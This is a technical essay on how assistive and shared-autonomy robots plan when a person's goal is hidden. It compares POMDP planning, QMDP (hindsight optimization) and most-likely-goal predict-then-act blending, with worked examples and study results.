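# Assistive robots that plan on their current estimate of a person, and the information they give up

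## Planning when the person's goal is hidden

An assistive robot helps a person with a task the person chose, such as picking up an object or cooking a meal. Cameras and joint sensors usually give the robot enough information about the physical scene, but they do not reveal what the person wants, how attentive the person is, or how the person will react when the robot moves. These unobserved facts make up the *hidden human state*. The robot has to infer them from what the person does, and it has to start helping before it is certain, because it would be of little use if it waited. A mathematical theory of how best to act in this situation has existed for decades, but the computation takes too long for most robots. Engineers therefore use shortcuts, and they disagree about how much is lost by doing so.

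A person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm toward one of two cups on a table, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. Joysticks are noisy and often have fewer directions of movement than the arm, which makes steering tedious, so the arm's software adds movements of its own. Roboticists call this arrangement shared autonomy, and Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) study it in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. The person never tells the software which cup they want, so it must infer the goal from the joystick input alone, and at the start a push forward is equally consistent with either cup.

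### From a known state to a belief

If the software did know which cup the person wanted, it would face a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a cost C(s, a) for each action in each state. (Much of the literature counts rewards instead, which changes only the sign.) The next state depends on the present state and action alone; this is the Markov property. Solving the MDP means finding, for every state, the action that keeps the total expected cost lowest. The value function V(s) records that lowest total:

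V(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and the discount factor γ makes later costs count for less. Standard methods solve such problems in polynomial time, so the computation required grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows part of the state to be hidden from the planner. It adds a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation. In the cup scene, the state consists of the arm's position x, which the software can measure, and the person's goal g, which is hidden. The observations are the joystick movements. The robot's actions change x but not g. The cost depends on both, because a movement that has a low cost when the person wants the left cup may have a high cost when they want the right one.

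Because the person's goal stays fixed, the model is simpler than a general POMDP. Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016), in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, prove that when the hidden part of the state is constant, the POMDP is equivalent to a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each value the hidden part could take. Here, the person wants the left cup in one MDP and the right cup in the other, and the planner must choose the arm's actions without being given which MDP it is in.

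The planner works from a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden state, instead of the state itself. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) show in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that a correctly computed belief summarises the whole history, so no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the next decision. They also consider keeping only the most probable state, but reject this as insufficient in general because a good choice depends on how uncertain the agent is. A lost robot, for example, may do best to look for a landmark. With the cups, a belief that slightly favours the left cup and one that puts nearly all the probability on it have the same most probable state, but they can require different movements.

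### How a joystick movement changes the belief

After each human action the robot revises its belief by Bayes' rule. In the form that Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, use, with the hidden state written as g:

b′(g) ∝ b(g) · P(human action | situation, robot action, g)

The robot multiplies its old probability for each goal by how likely the observed action would be if that were the person's goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. A push to the left is likely if the person wants the left cup and unlikely if they want the right one, so the left cup becomes more probable. A push forward is about equally likely in both cases, so it barely changes the probabilities.

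The second factor is the *human model*, and the update is only as good as this model. It usually makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(−cost), where the cost is measured against the person's own goal. A joystick movement whose cost is one unit higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times less probable. People in this model mostly do sensible things, sometimes do slightly wasteful things and rarely do absurd ones. Javdani and colleagues include everything that follows a movement in its cost, so a push with a low immediate cost still has a high total cost if it leads away from the cup. Researchers can learn such cost functions from demonstrations by people whose goals are known.

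An assisted arm's path combines the person's movements with the software's, so a program should not treat the whole path as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, and it rated the left cup as the more likely goal, it would move the arm left and then count that movement as further evidence for the left cup. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by using only the joystick inputs as evidence.

The update also includes the robot's own action, and the later argument depends on this. In the driving problem that Sadigh and colleagues study, a human driver reacts to what the robot car does, so the robot's choice of manoeuvre affects how much the reaction reveals. Javdani and colleagues assume that the person steers without taking the assistance into account, but the robot still has some influence through the arm's position. Both goals call for the same push when the arm is far from the table, but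 for different pushes when it is close to the cups.

### Why the exact solution gathers information unprompted

A POMDP has a value function too, defined over beliefs instead of states:

V(b) = min over a of [ Σ b(s) C(s, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) V(b after a and o) ]

The first sum is the expected cost of acting now. The second runs over the robot's possible next observations, here the person's possible joystick movements, and takes the value of the belief that would result from each.

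Information affects the answer through the second sum, although the equation has no separate term for it. A planner whose belief is evenly split between goals cannot choose movements that suit the person well, so its expected cost is higher than when its belief strongly favours one goal. An action that draws an informative response makes the belief more certain on average. The planner chooses that action when the expected reduction in future cost exceeds the action's extra immediate cost. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to gather information, since every action does some of both.

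In one example, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the good door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. If the agent has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door loses 45 points on average, so listening is better. When the game restarts after each opened door, the optimal policy is to listen until the sounds from one side outnumber those from the other by two. If the accuracy of listening falls to 0.65, the required lead rises to five. The rule for when to stop listening follows from the point values and probabilities, without anyone programming it.

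### Why robots rarely compute it

Even with two cups there are infinitely many beliefs, one for every way of dividing the probability between them. For a given number of remaining steps, exact methods write V(b) as a finite set of linear functions, but this set can grow very quickly. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows that in the worst case n functions at one step become |A| · n^|Θ| at the next, where |A| is the number of actions and |Θ| the number of observations. His test problem is a maze of 20 rooms with six actions and eight observations. Starting from a single function, the set could contain 6 functions after one step, about 10 million after two and more than 10^56 after three. Many of these are redundant, but identifying the useful ones is intractable, and the three exact algorithms tried on the maze failed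 to get close to an optimal solution. A robot arm has continuous positions and continuous joystick inputs, and it has to respond while the person is still pushing the joystick.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes an efficient algorithm even less likely than for NP-complete problems. It also shows that an efficient implementation of the optimal policy most likely cannot exist, even after unlimited precomputation. Over an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case.

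These worst-case results apply to exact solutions, and approximate solvers have done much better. Chen and colleagues describe two, POMCP and DESPOT, that look ahead from the current belief by sampling possible futures, and they cite an autonomous vehicle that used DESPOT to drive through a crowd in real time. But the optimal policy remained impractical to compute even for the simplified problems of Chen and colleagues, in which the hidden quantity never changes at random.

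### Three assumptions about future information

Much of the computation in planning goes into working out what the robot might learn later and how that would change its plans. Planners for assistance differ in what they assume about this later learning.

Some planners choose actions as if no further information about the person's goal will arrive. Hauser's *Recognition, Prediction, and Planning for Assisted Teleoperation of Freeform Tasks* presents a system that estimates the user's task and keeps updating the robot's trajectory. According to Javdani and colleagues, each of its plans minimises the expected cost under the current belief as if that belief were final. The robot executes part of the plan, the predictor revises the belief, and the planner starts again. Hauser's cost is a squared distance, so if the belief were split evenly between the two cups, the plan would aim the arm at the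 point midway between them. A *most-likely-state planner* also acts as if there were nothing left to learn, because it treats the most probable goal as the true one.

QMDP, also known as hindsight optimization, assumes the opposite, that everything will become known at the next step. The survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) states the assumption as "all partial observability disappear after a single step". The planner can then solve the problem separately for each cup, as an ordinary MDP, and average the results over the belief. With both cups still ahead, it moves the arm forward, because that helps in either case and the choice between left and right can wait. One step later the goal is usually still uncertain, and the planner makes the same assumption again.

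A full POMDP planner assumes that it will receive information about the person's goal as its human model predicts. The robot's actions affect how much information it receives and how soon.

QMDP is too optimistic. Hauskrecht proves that its value estimate is never worse than the true optimum, because knowing the state can only help. Planning as if nothing more will be learned is too pessimistic, since a robot that does receive information could always ignore it and follow the same plan. The true value lies between the two estimates. More important for the dispute, both shortcuts fix in advance how much the robot will learn, whatever the arm does, so neither gives an action credit for drawing out information about the person's goal.

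Hauskrecht notes that a QMDP planner does sometimes choose investigative actions. In the tiger problem, when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, listening carries a penalty of 1 and opening a door carries an average penalty of 45, so a QMDP planner listens. It does so because listening is a low-penalty way to wait until the tiger's location is revealed, which the planner assumes will happen whatever it hears. It would give listening exactly the same score if the sounds were pure noise.

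### The objection to planning on the current estimate

A robot that uses either shortcut still learns, because each new human action updates its belief. This is *passive estimation*, in which the robot uses whatever evidence the person happens to provide. The robot could instead *probe*, choosing an action at least partly because the person's reaction will be informative. For example, the arm might move towards the left cup to see whether the person pulls it back. Sadigh and colleagues expect their method to produce this kind of behaviour in shared autonomy, but they tested it on cars, where the robot edges into a lane to find out whether another driver is paying attention.

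In their 2016 paper, they write that earlier work on assistance planned on the current estimate of the person and adjusted it at every step because POMDP solvers are slow. They object that these approximations "sacrifice an important aspect of POMDPs: the ability to actively gather information". They criticize planners that use the entire belief as well as those that use only the most likely state, and cite the QMDP system of Javdani and colleagues as an example. They acknowledge one exception, by Nikolaidis and colleagues, who proposed solving the full POMDP, but for discrete states and actions.

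Javdani and colleagues had already acknowledged that their planner never tries to gather information, which they consider partly an advantage for shared autonomy. The person moves the joystick continuously, so the robot receives evidence without seeking it. The method is fast enough to react to each input, and it will not work against the user to learn something. They also expect that people would find it frustrating if a robot treated them as an oracle to consult.

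The two groups agree on what the shortcut omits but differ on whether the omission matters, which depends largely on how much a person reveals unprompted. Someone steering towards a cup eventually has to turn left or right, which reveals the goal. A driver holding a steady lane may look the same whether attentive or distracted until another car does something. Even in the driving case, Sadigh and colleagues claim only that their method estimates the human state better, not that it solves the overall planning problem better. Probing for a better estimate is worthwhile only if the robot then does the whole task better, counting the effects of the probe itself.

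## Acting on the most likely goal

Two lines are enough to define a most-likely-state planner. For each possible goal g, let Q(x, a, g) be the total expected cost of taking action a in situation x and then acting as well as possible. The planner chooses

g* = the goal with the highest probability b(g)

a* = the action with the lowest Q(x, a, g*)

The robot plans only for g*, the most likely goal. If the person's next movement makes another goal more likely, the robot replans for that goal. Kaelbling and colleagues were right that this cannot work in general, but in many situations it loses little, and in one situation a closely related rule loses nothing.

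### Robots unsure of their own position

Roboticists in the 1990s used the same rule for a different hidden state, the robot's own location. In *Acting Uncertainty*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996) formulate a mobile robot's choice of actions as a POMDP and compare heuristic strategies for it in simulation and on a robot. One of the simplest heuristics is to act as if the robot is in its most likely position, and a Stanford University robot had already won a competition using it.

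The 1994 contest required the robot to leave one room, travel along corridors and enter another, using a map without distances. Its sonar was poor and missed about 40% of closed doors in one Stanford building. The robot therefore kept a list of places where it might be, weighted by likelihood, and planned a route from the most likely one. It followed that route until it arrived, but planned again if the most likely place was no longer on the route.

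This greatly reduced computation. With four actions, planning ten steps from one assumed position means searching about a million possibilities. Preparing for each of 15 possible sensor readings at every step as well means searching about 6 × 10^17. The robot lost little by planning this way, because it was usually unsure only about how far along a corridor it had travelled, and driving forward was the right action from every candidate position. It could correct a wrong guess at the next clear landmark.

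The robot's builders made an exception at the destination. If the robot's most likely position was at the right door but another position was nearly as likely, it drove on to the end of the corridor to determine where it was, then came back. The builders also warned that the method could be deadly near a staircase, where the robot might do something irreversible before detecting its mistake.

### When a single estimate is exactly optimal

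Control theory supplies a stronger argument. Suppose the state x of a system changes according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where u is the control, A and B are known, and w is random noise that simply adds to the result. The controller receives measurements that are also linear in x, with their own additive noise. The cost is quadratic, so it grows with the square of the state's distance from the target and the square of the control effort. The optimal controller for this system computes the expected value of the state, x̂, and applies whatever control would be best if x̂ were exactly right. Engineers call this property *certainty equivalence*.

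One dimension is enough to see why it holds. Write the true state as the estimate plus an error, x = x̂ + e. The error averages zero given the measurements, so

E[x²] = x̂² + Var(e)

The control changes the estimate x̂ but not the error variance Var(e), because it shifts the real system and the estimate by the same known amount, B·u, which cancels out of the error. Uncertainty therefore adds the same amount to the cost of every control, at this step and every later one, so the controller can ignore it when choosing. No control makes future estimates more accurate, so probing would be wasted effort.

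The result depends on all of these conditions. If the cost is not quadratic, the average state may not be enough to identify the best control. If B is unknown, or if the system's movements affect how much the sensors pick up, some controls give the controller more information than others, which is the starting point of dual control.

The rule that certainty equivalence supports also differs slightly from the one assistive robots use, because it plans on the mean of the belief, while they plan on the most probable state. The two are the same when the belief is bell-shaped (Gaussian), as it might be when a person wants the arm to stop somewhere along a shelf. But when the person wants one of two cups on a table, the mean is a point between them, where there is nothing to pick up. No theorem justifies heading for the more likely cup, so the case for doing so has to rest on how well it helps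 people.

### From a predicted goal to a blended command

In shared autonomy, or assistive teleoperation, the rule is *predict-then-act*. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) sets out the steps.

The software begins by predicting a goal. It can simply choose the object closest to where the person is now steering, but this ignores where the person came from. A better method uses the whole path:

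P(g | path) ∝ P(g) · exp(−[C(path so far) + C*(here to g)]) / exp(−C*(start to g))

C is the cost of a path, and C* is the lowest possible cost. The formula compares the cost of reaching g through the arm's present position with the lowest cost of reaching g from the start. A goal becomes less likely if the person's path would be a long detour on the way to it. Suppose cost is path length in units of 10 cm, and the person has steered the arm 30 cm. Cup A was 40 cm from the start and is now 25 cm away, so the path is a 15 cm detour for someone who wants A. Cup B was 60 cm away and is now 31 cm away, a detour of 1 cm. If the cups were equally likely at first, B now has a probability of about 80%, even though A is nearer.

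The software then plans a motion to the predicted goal. With one goal fixed, this is an ordinary planning problem, and an engineer can use a full motion planner that avoids clutter and chooses a good grasp. The robot doesn't have to imitate how the person steers. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users move one joint at a time to make the task manageable, which is unnecessary for a planner.

The software then computes its confidence. One of their measures uses only the distance d to the predicted goal and a cutoff distance D:

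c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Confidence in a predicted goal can be based on the person's distance from it, on the assumption that the prediction becomes more credible as they get closer. It is zero at distance D or beyond and rises linearly to one at the goal. If D is 40 cm, confidence is zero at 50 cm, 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. Confidence can also be the probability that the predictor assigns to the goal.

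Finally, the robot blends the two commands:

robot's next position = (1 − α)·U + α·P

U is the position set by the person's input, P is the position set by the plan, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the robot's confidence in its prediction. At α = 0.5, an input that would have put the hand 4 cm off course puts it only 2 cm off if the prediction is right. A timid robot raises α gradually and never takes over completely, while an aggressive one takes over as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), a journal article by the same researchers the following year, concluded that the blend should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

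### What the person gains

The robot needs only one plan at a time, so it can respond quickly. It moves towards one object, which makes its motion easy to interpret. While it is unsure, α is small and the person has most of the control. Dragan and Srinivasa also prove that a blended arm cannot get permanently stuck while the person keeps trying new inputs, except in contrived cases, such as a plan that always exactly cancels the person's input.

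The researchers tested the scheme with eight students, who steered an arm to grasp the farther of two objects. In half the trials the robot was told the goal, and in the other half it always predicted the nearer object, so it was wrong until the person's input came closer to the right one. Wrong predictions added about 30 seconds to a task on average. Aggressive help was slower overall, but on hard tasks with a correct prediction it was faster for every participant. The researchers estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure is rough, since it comes from eight people and one kind of task, but it means that a good enough predictor can justify letting the robot take over almost completely.

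The study also contains the best reply to the objection that such robots give up information. When the aggressive robot set off towards the wrong object, people quickly steered against it. Their resistance lowered its confidence, and it gave control back. The mistake produced much of the evidence that a deliberate probe would have, even though the robot had not moved in order to learn. If people reliably resist such mistakes, the robot may not need to plan to gather that evidence.

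But people did not always give the robot good evidence of their goals. They steered less precisely under aggressive assistance, which made their goals harder to predict. Some followed the robot's motion without realising they were no longer in control. This is harmless when the robot predicts the goal correctly, but someone who follows a wrong prediction never corrects it. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that a robot might take purposeful actions to tell its hypotheses apart.

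Predict-then-act became common enough that Javdani and colleagues treated a version with blending as the standard method and tested their QMDP planner against it.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the person wants cup A and a 40% chance that they want cup B. Cup A is full to the brim, so fetching it for someone who wants B carries a penalty of 30. The penalty for fetching B for someone who wants A is 10, and a correct choice has no penalty.

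Expected cost of fetching A = 0.4 × 30 = 12

Expected cost of fetching B = 0.6 × 10 = 6

A most-likely-state planner fetches A because A is more probable. A planner that averages over the belief fetches B and halves the expected loss. If p is the probability of A, fetching A is better only when 10p exceeds 30(1 − p), so p must exceed 75%. When p is between 50% and 75%, the most-likely-state planner picks the worse cup.

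This loss comes from ignoring the 40% chance that the person wants B, and is separate from the dispute about probing. An engineer could repair the example by requiring 75% confidence before the robot fetches A and only 25% before it fetches B. But those cutoffs come from averaging the penalties over the belief, and a single cutoff for both cups would not work. The most-likely-state rule is safest where mistakes in either direction are about equally bad, or where the person can easily undo them.

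### Why a threshold can leave the robot idle

Many systems avoid bad guesses by waiting to help until one goal passes a confidence threshold, which can take a long time. If the threshold is 80% and there are two equally likely cups, the person's movements must be four times as probable under one goal as under the other before the robot helps. With ten equally likely objects, the movements must be 36 times as probable under the leading goal as under each of the other nine.

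If all ten objects stand together at the far end of a table, no goal is clearly more likely than the others at first, so the robot doesn't help during the long approach. It could have helped there without knowing which object the person wanted. Lowering the threshold makes the robot act sooner, but it then commits to one object on weaker evidence.

The distance formula also gives odd results. With D at 40 cm, the robot gives no help reaching a cup 50 cm away, even if it is the only object on the table. When the arm is 10 cm from each of two cups, the formula gives a confidence of 0.75 in whichever cup the software predicts, even if the belief is evenly split between them.

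An idle robot leaves the person in charge and does no damage. That is reasonable if the person steers well, but it is a poor choice if they find joystick control exhausting.

### Newer systems, one goal at a time

The approach remains in wide use. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and counted 32 on systems that blend inputs and 22 on systems that infer an intent or goal. A paper can be in more than one category, and the counts do not separate systems that settle on one goal from those that weigh several.

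Several recent systems infer the goal with a vision-language model (VLM), which interprets images together with text. This lets them recognise tasks beyond a preprogrammed list of target positions. The robot's movements often come from a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a policy normally takes one instruction, so the software has to choose one. The system in *I See What You Want* (2026) chooses once, at handover. It predicts the person's mission from video of the steering so far, and the VLA policy then carries it out. The policy receives only the predicted mission, not the alternatives or their probabilities.

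Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, keep blending throughout the task. Their VLM scores five possible instructions, and a Bayesian filter combines each new score with earlier ones. The filter matters because a system that follows the leading goal changes direction whenever the lead changes. In one recorded example the raw predictions switched 24 times and the filtered ones twice. The price is that the filter can react late when the person really does change their mind. The robot's share of the command is

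w = σ(5·(p·k − 0.4) − δ)

Here p is the confidence in the chosen instruction, k is an estimate of how well the robot can carry it out, δ measures how much the two commands differ, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps w between 0 and 1. When confidence in the goal is low, control shifts back to the person, but the robot keeps a share of 5% to 12% even when p is zero.

Twelve people tried the system on picking, placing and stacking tasks. They succeeded in 92% of trials with the full formula and in 83% with no assistance. When the researchers removed k, so that the robot's share depended on its confidence about the goal and not on its ability, success fell to 44%, which suggests that a robot can hinder someone even when it has identified their goal. Everyone did the unassisted trials first, so practice may have inflated the full system's advantage over no assistance, but the researchers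 balanced the order of the assisted methods. On recorded trials, the VLM's top choice was right about 79% of the time. That is below the 84% implied by the 2012 break-even estimate, though the estimate may not apply to such a different arm and task.

In *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a person steers a mobile robot with two arms while a VLM lists plausible tasks in the background. Several parallel calls to a second VLM each pick the most likely one. If too few of them agree, the robot stays silent and the person keeps steering. Once enough agree, the robot announces its guess aloud, and the person accepts or rejects it with a key press. The robot takes over only if the person accepts.

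In a study, 13 able-bodied participants completed 88.9% of tasks with Casper and 76.4% when steering unassisted, taking an average of 219 and 256 seconds respectively. With two older methods of inferring the target, using the same robot skills, they completed only 40.3% and 45.0%, so help based on a poor prediction was again worse than no help. In separate tests on recorded steering, removing the agreement check led to more false predictions, regardless of how much of the recording the VLM received.

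The key press lets the person reject a wrong guess before the robot moves. It also gives Casper a direct way to ask what the person wants, but Casper asks only after the VLM calls agree. An answer would be most informative while they disagree, yet during that time Casper just waits for the person to steer further.

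## Acting on the whole belief with QMDP

Predict-then-act reduces the belief to a single goal, which is why it can fetch the wrong cup at 60% confidence and why it stays idle in front of ten objects. QMDP takes account of every goal the person might have. For each goal g, let Q_g(x, a) be the total cost of taking action a in situation x and then acting as well as possible for someone who wants g. QMDP multiplies each of these costs by the probability of the goal and adds them up:

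Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

The robot takes the action with the lowest total, observes what the person does, updates the belief and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the cost of reaching a cup is the distance left to travel, and the two cups stand 40 cm from the robot's hand, one 30° to the left of straight ahead and the other 30° to the right. If the robot believes both cups are equally likely to be the goal, QMDP moves the hand straight ahead, because moving 1 cm in that direction brings it about 0.87 cm closer to both. Moving 1 cm directly toward the left cup would bring it 1 cm closer to that cup but only 0.5 cm closer to the other, an average of 0.75 cm. If the left cup has a probability of 70%, the best direction is 13° to the left, and at 90% it is 25°. A most-likely-state planner would head 30° to the left in both cases, and even at 51%.

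### Why the estimated cost is too low

The robot has to choose a policy, a rule for picking actions from what it has observed, before it knows the goal. The lowest cost it can expect is therefore the lowest average that any one policy achieves:

V*(b) = min over π of Σ b(g) · V_g^π(x)

Here V_g^π(x) is the cost of following policy π when the person wants g. QMDP moves the minimum inside the sum:

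V_QMDP(b) = Σ b(g) · min over π of V_g^π(x)

Each goal now gets its own best policy, as if the robot could choose after learning what the person wants.

Suppose a robot can choose among three policies. Going directly to the left cup costs 4 if the person wants that cup and 10 if they want the right one. Going directly to the right cup has the reverse costs. Moving forward until the person turns costs 5 in either case. If the robot believes both goals are equally likely, the average costs are 7, 7 and 5, so the true cost of acting optimally is 5. QMDP instead averages the lowest cost for each goal, which is 4 in both cases. Its estimate is therefore 4, which the robot could achieve only by knowing the goal in advance.

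The same is true of any set of policies. No policy can have a lower cost for a goal than the best policy for that goal, so no policy's average cost across goals can be lower than the average of those best costs. V_QMDP(b) is therefore a lower bound on V*(b), as Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. The bound applies only to QMDP's estimate, and the actual cost of following QMDP is on average at least V*(b).

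The optimal value therefore lies between the value QMDP predicts and the value a robot actually achieves by following QMDP. *Configuration Lattices for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Koval, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) uses both as bounds to speed up the search in a full POMDP planner, taking one from QMDP's estimate and the other from simulated runs of a QMDP policy. When the bounds are close, little improvement over QMDP is possible and the search finishes quickly.

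Javdani and colleagues credit QMDP to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's 1995 paper on ways to handle larger POMDPs, *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. They trace its other name, hindsight optimization, to work by Chong, Givan and Chang (2000) on network control and by Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) on planning with chance outcomes. In hindsight optimization, a planner samples ways that chance events might turn out, finds the best plan for each as if the outcome were known in advance, and averages the results. When an arm moves predictably and the person's goal is the only unknown, this gives the QMDP formula.

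### What the score leaves out

Written out in full, the QMDP score is

Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) · [ C_g(x, a) + Σ T(x, a, x′) V_g(x′) ]

The exact equation for V(b) contains P(o | b, a), the probability of each observation after an action. The QMDP score lacks this term, so two actions with the same cost and the same physical effect under every goal get the same score, even if the person's reaction would reveal the goal after one action and nothing after the other.

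Suppose the arm can make the same advance with its gripper level or tilted towards the left cup. Tilting adds a penalty of 0.01. A person who wanted the right cup would object at once, and knowing the goal that early would reduce later penalties by 2. An exact planner therefore tilts the gripper. QMDP rates the tilt as 0.01 worse because it assumes the robot will know the goal at the next step whichever movement it makes.

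As in the tiger problem, a QMDP robot can still gather information when the informative action is also the best choice on other grounds. It advances between the two cups because that brings it closer to both. The pushes it receives there reveal more than those it receives farther away, but this is a side effect. The robot would take the shorter approach even if one a centimetre longer would reveal more.

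### From the joystick to the arm

Javdani and colleagues built a controller for a joystick-driven arm on this rule in 2015 and extended it in 2017. Each cycle starts with the joystick. For someone who wants goal g, the probability of an input u in situation x is

P(u | x, g) = exp( V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u) )

where V_g and Q_g now measure the person's own costs. The exponent is zero for a perfect push and becomes more negative the more effort the push would waste. The program multiplies these probabilities over all the inputs so far. If the belief starts out even and the person makes three pushes, each wasting half a unit more for the right cup than for the left, the left cup is then about 4.5 times as probable, or 82%.

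The program also needs the cost of finishing the task for each goal. An object usually has many suitable grasps; in one illustration, a ball has 16. The person is assumed to accept any of them, so the program uses the lowest cost among them. It can take the minimum over grasps because the robot chooses the grasp, but it has to average over objects because the person chooses the object.

Javdani and colleagues wrote the cost function by hand, after noticing that people move quickly when the hand is far from an object and slow down to line it up. The cost per step is therefore constant beyond a certain distance from the grasp position, then falls steadily to zero as the hand moves closer. For an arm moving at constant speed, each goal pulls at full strength from far away and more weakly close up, so the help fades towards the end of the movement and the person can adjust the final position.

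The cost of finishing the task depends on what the person will do for the rest of it, and predicting that at every step is slow. The program could sample future inputs from the human model or use only the most likely ones. Javdani and colleagues made the simpler assumption that the person lets go of the joystick and the robot completes the task alone, which they call "robot takes over". The cost then has a closed formula, and errors in the human model can't affect it, though they can still affect the belief.

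Taken literally, this assumption conflicts with QMDP's other assumption, that the robot will know the goal one step from now, because someone who has let go of the joystick provides no evidence. Both assumptions are meant to make the calculation fast. With them, the program uses the human model only to interpret past inputs and never to predict future ones, so it cannot work out which of its movements would prompt an informative response.

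Finally, the robot computes a movement down the gradient of the expected cost, the direction in which the cost falls fastest, and adds it to the person's command. The cycle runs 50 times a second. In an example with a canteen, a block and a cup, the hand drifts to the position with the lowest expected cost while the joystick is idle. When the person pushes forward, the objects in that direction become more probable. When the person pushes left, one object becomes clearly the most probable, and the robot starts turning the hand to grasp it.

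### Why the arm's own movement is not evidence

Many goal predictors, including Dragan and Srinivasa's path formula, use only the arm's starting and current positions, so movement caused by the robot's assistance also counts as evidence of the person's goal. A small calculation shows how quickly the resulting feedback loop develops.

In the earlier example with the cups at 40 cm, the left cup has a probability of 70%. The arm moves 10 cm by itself along its preferred line, 13° to the left. This adds about 0.6 cm to the path to the left cup and 3.4 cm to the path to the right one. With cost in units of 10 cm, as before, the path formula raises the left cup's probability from 70% to about 76%, even though the person has not touched the joystick. The arm then turns further left, and the next update raises the probability again.

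Javdani and colleagues call this positive feedback. Their program scores each joystick input at the position where the person made it, so the belief stays at 70% while the joystick is idle.

The rule also ignores some evidence. A person who watches the arm head for the left cup and doesn't intervene is probably content with it, but the human model assumes that people steer without regard to the assistance, so the lack of an objection doesn't count as evidence. Javdani and colleagues knew this was a simplification, and in 2015 they proposed modelling the interaction as a game so that the program could account for people adapting to its help.

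### The case for ignoring information

Javdani and colleagues defend QMDP on the grounds that the person gives constant joystick input, which they expect to be informative whenever the choice of movement matters. If the same movement is best for several goals, the robot can make it without knowing which goal the person has. If the best movements differ, people with different goals give different inputs, and the belief shifts towards the goal that the person's input serves best.

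This argument is stronger for their system than in general because they gave the robot the same cost function as the person, so both have to choose between goals at the same point. These points match less closely when the joystick can't express everything the robot has to decide. In their feeding experiment, a joystick with two directions of movement controlled an arm with six, and people pressed a button to switch among three modes. If two bites of food lay in the same direction but needed different fork angles, someone still steering sideways could not yet show which angle they wanted.

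Another argument for QMDP is that the robot can start helping immediately. It can advance towards a group of objects or turn a fork to point down at the plate while all the goals are still plausible. In the feeding experiment, a predict-then-act system took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach its confidence threshold.

Speed matters because, at 50 cycles a second, the program has only 20 milliseconds for each decision.

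A QMDP robot will not oppose the user in order to learn, but it can still oppose the user when its belief is wrong. If the belief wrongly favours the left cup, the robot pulls left while the person steers right. Some participants in the first study often found that they were steering against the assistance. The robot pulls only because its current belief implies that the movement will help, so the pull weakens as the person's corrections change that belief. A planner that values information might keep pulling to measure how hard the person resists.

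### What the pushing experiments found

Javdani and colleagues also draw on evidence from another field. In 2015 they wrote that QMDP "performs similarly to methods that consider explicit information gathering" when information arrives without effort, and in 2017 they repeated the claim in slightly different words. Both times they cited Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa (2014), *Pre- and Post-Contact Policy Decomposition for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*.

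In that work, a robot hand pushes an object until it can grasp it, using touch sensors to correct its movements. Koval and colleagues found the full POMDP intractable, so they split the policy at first contact. They used an approximate POMDP solver to compute the post-contact part in advance, and the robot searched for a path to first contact just before moving. They proved a bound on how far the combined policy's value can be from the optimum. According to the abstract, the policy also grasped objects faster and with a higher probability of success than a baseline policy.

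The abstract doesn't name the baseline, but Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa (2016) identify it as QMDP in a journal version with the same title. They compared the two policies on two objects in simulation and then validated the results on a real robot. The main finding is therefore that QMDP did worse than a planner that accounted for what the hand would feel, so this is a surprising paper to cite for the claim that the two perform similarly.

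The *Configuration Lattices* paper, from the same research group, shows how QMDP fails at this kind of task. In simulation, a hand had to push a bottle into its palm. Its estimate of the bottle's position had a standard deviation of about 5 mm in one direction and about 10 cm in the other. The hand moved 1 cm at a time, and a sensor on each of two fingertips detected only contact. Over 500 runs, QMDP succeeded less than 30% of the time because it pushed straight ahead without first locating the bottle. Two POMDP planners swept the hand sideways until a fingertip touched the bottle, then pushed the bottle into the palm. Koval and colleagues concluded that gathering information was necessary for the task, and described the result as consistent with earlier work, including the 2014 paper.

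The experiments also show that gathering information can have drawbacks. When obstacles stood on the table, planners that had learned to sweep sideways without accounting for the arm and its surroundings sometimes hit something so early that they did worse than QMDP. A planner that accounted for them succeeded more than 90% of the time in every scene, but it took up to 2.4 seconds to choose a single 1 cm movement, and it was slowest at the beginning, when it most needed information. QMDP took 1.6 millionths of a second on average, using values computed in advance. The slower planner's code was unoptimised and ran on one processor core, but 2.4 seconds is 120 cycles of the joystick controller.

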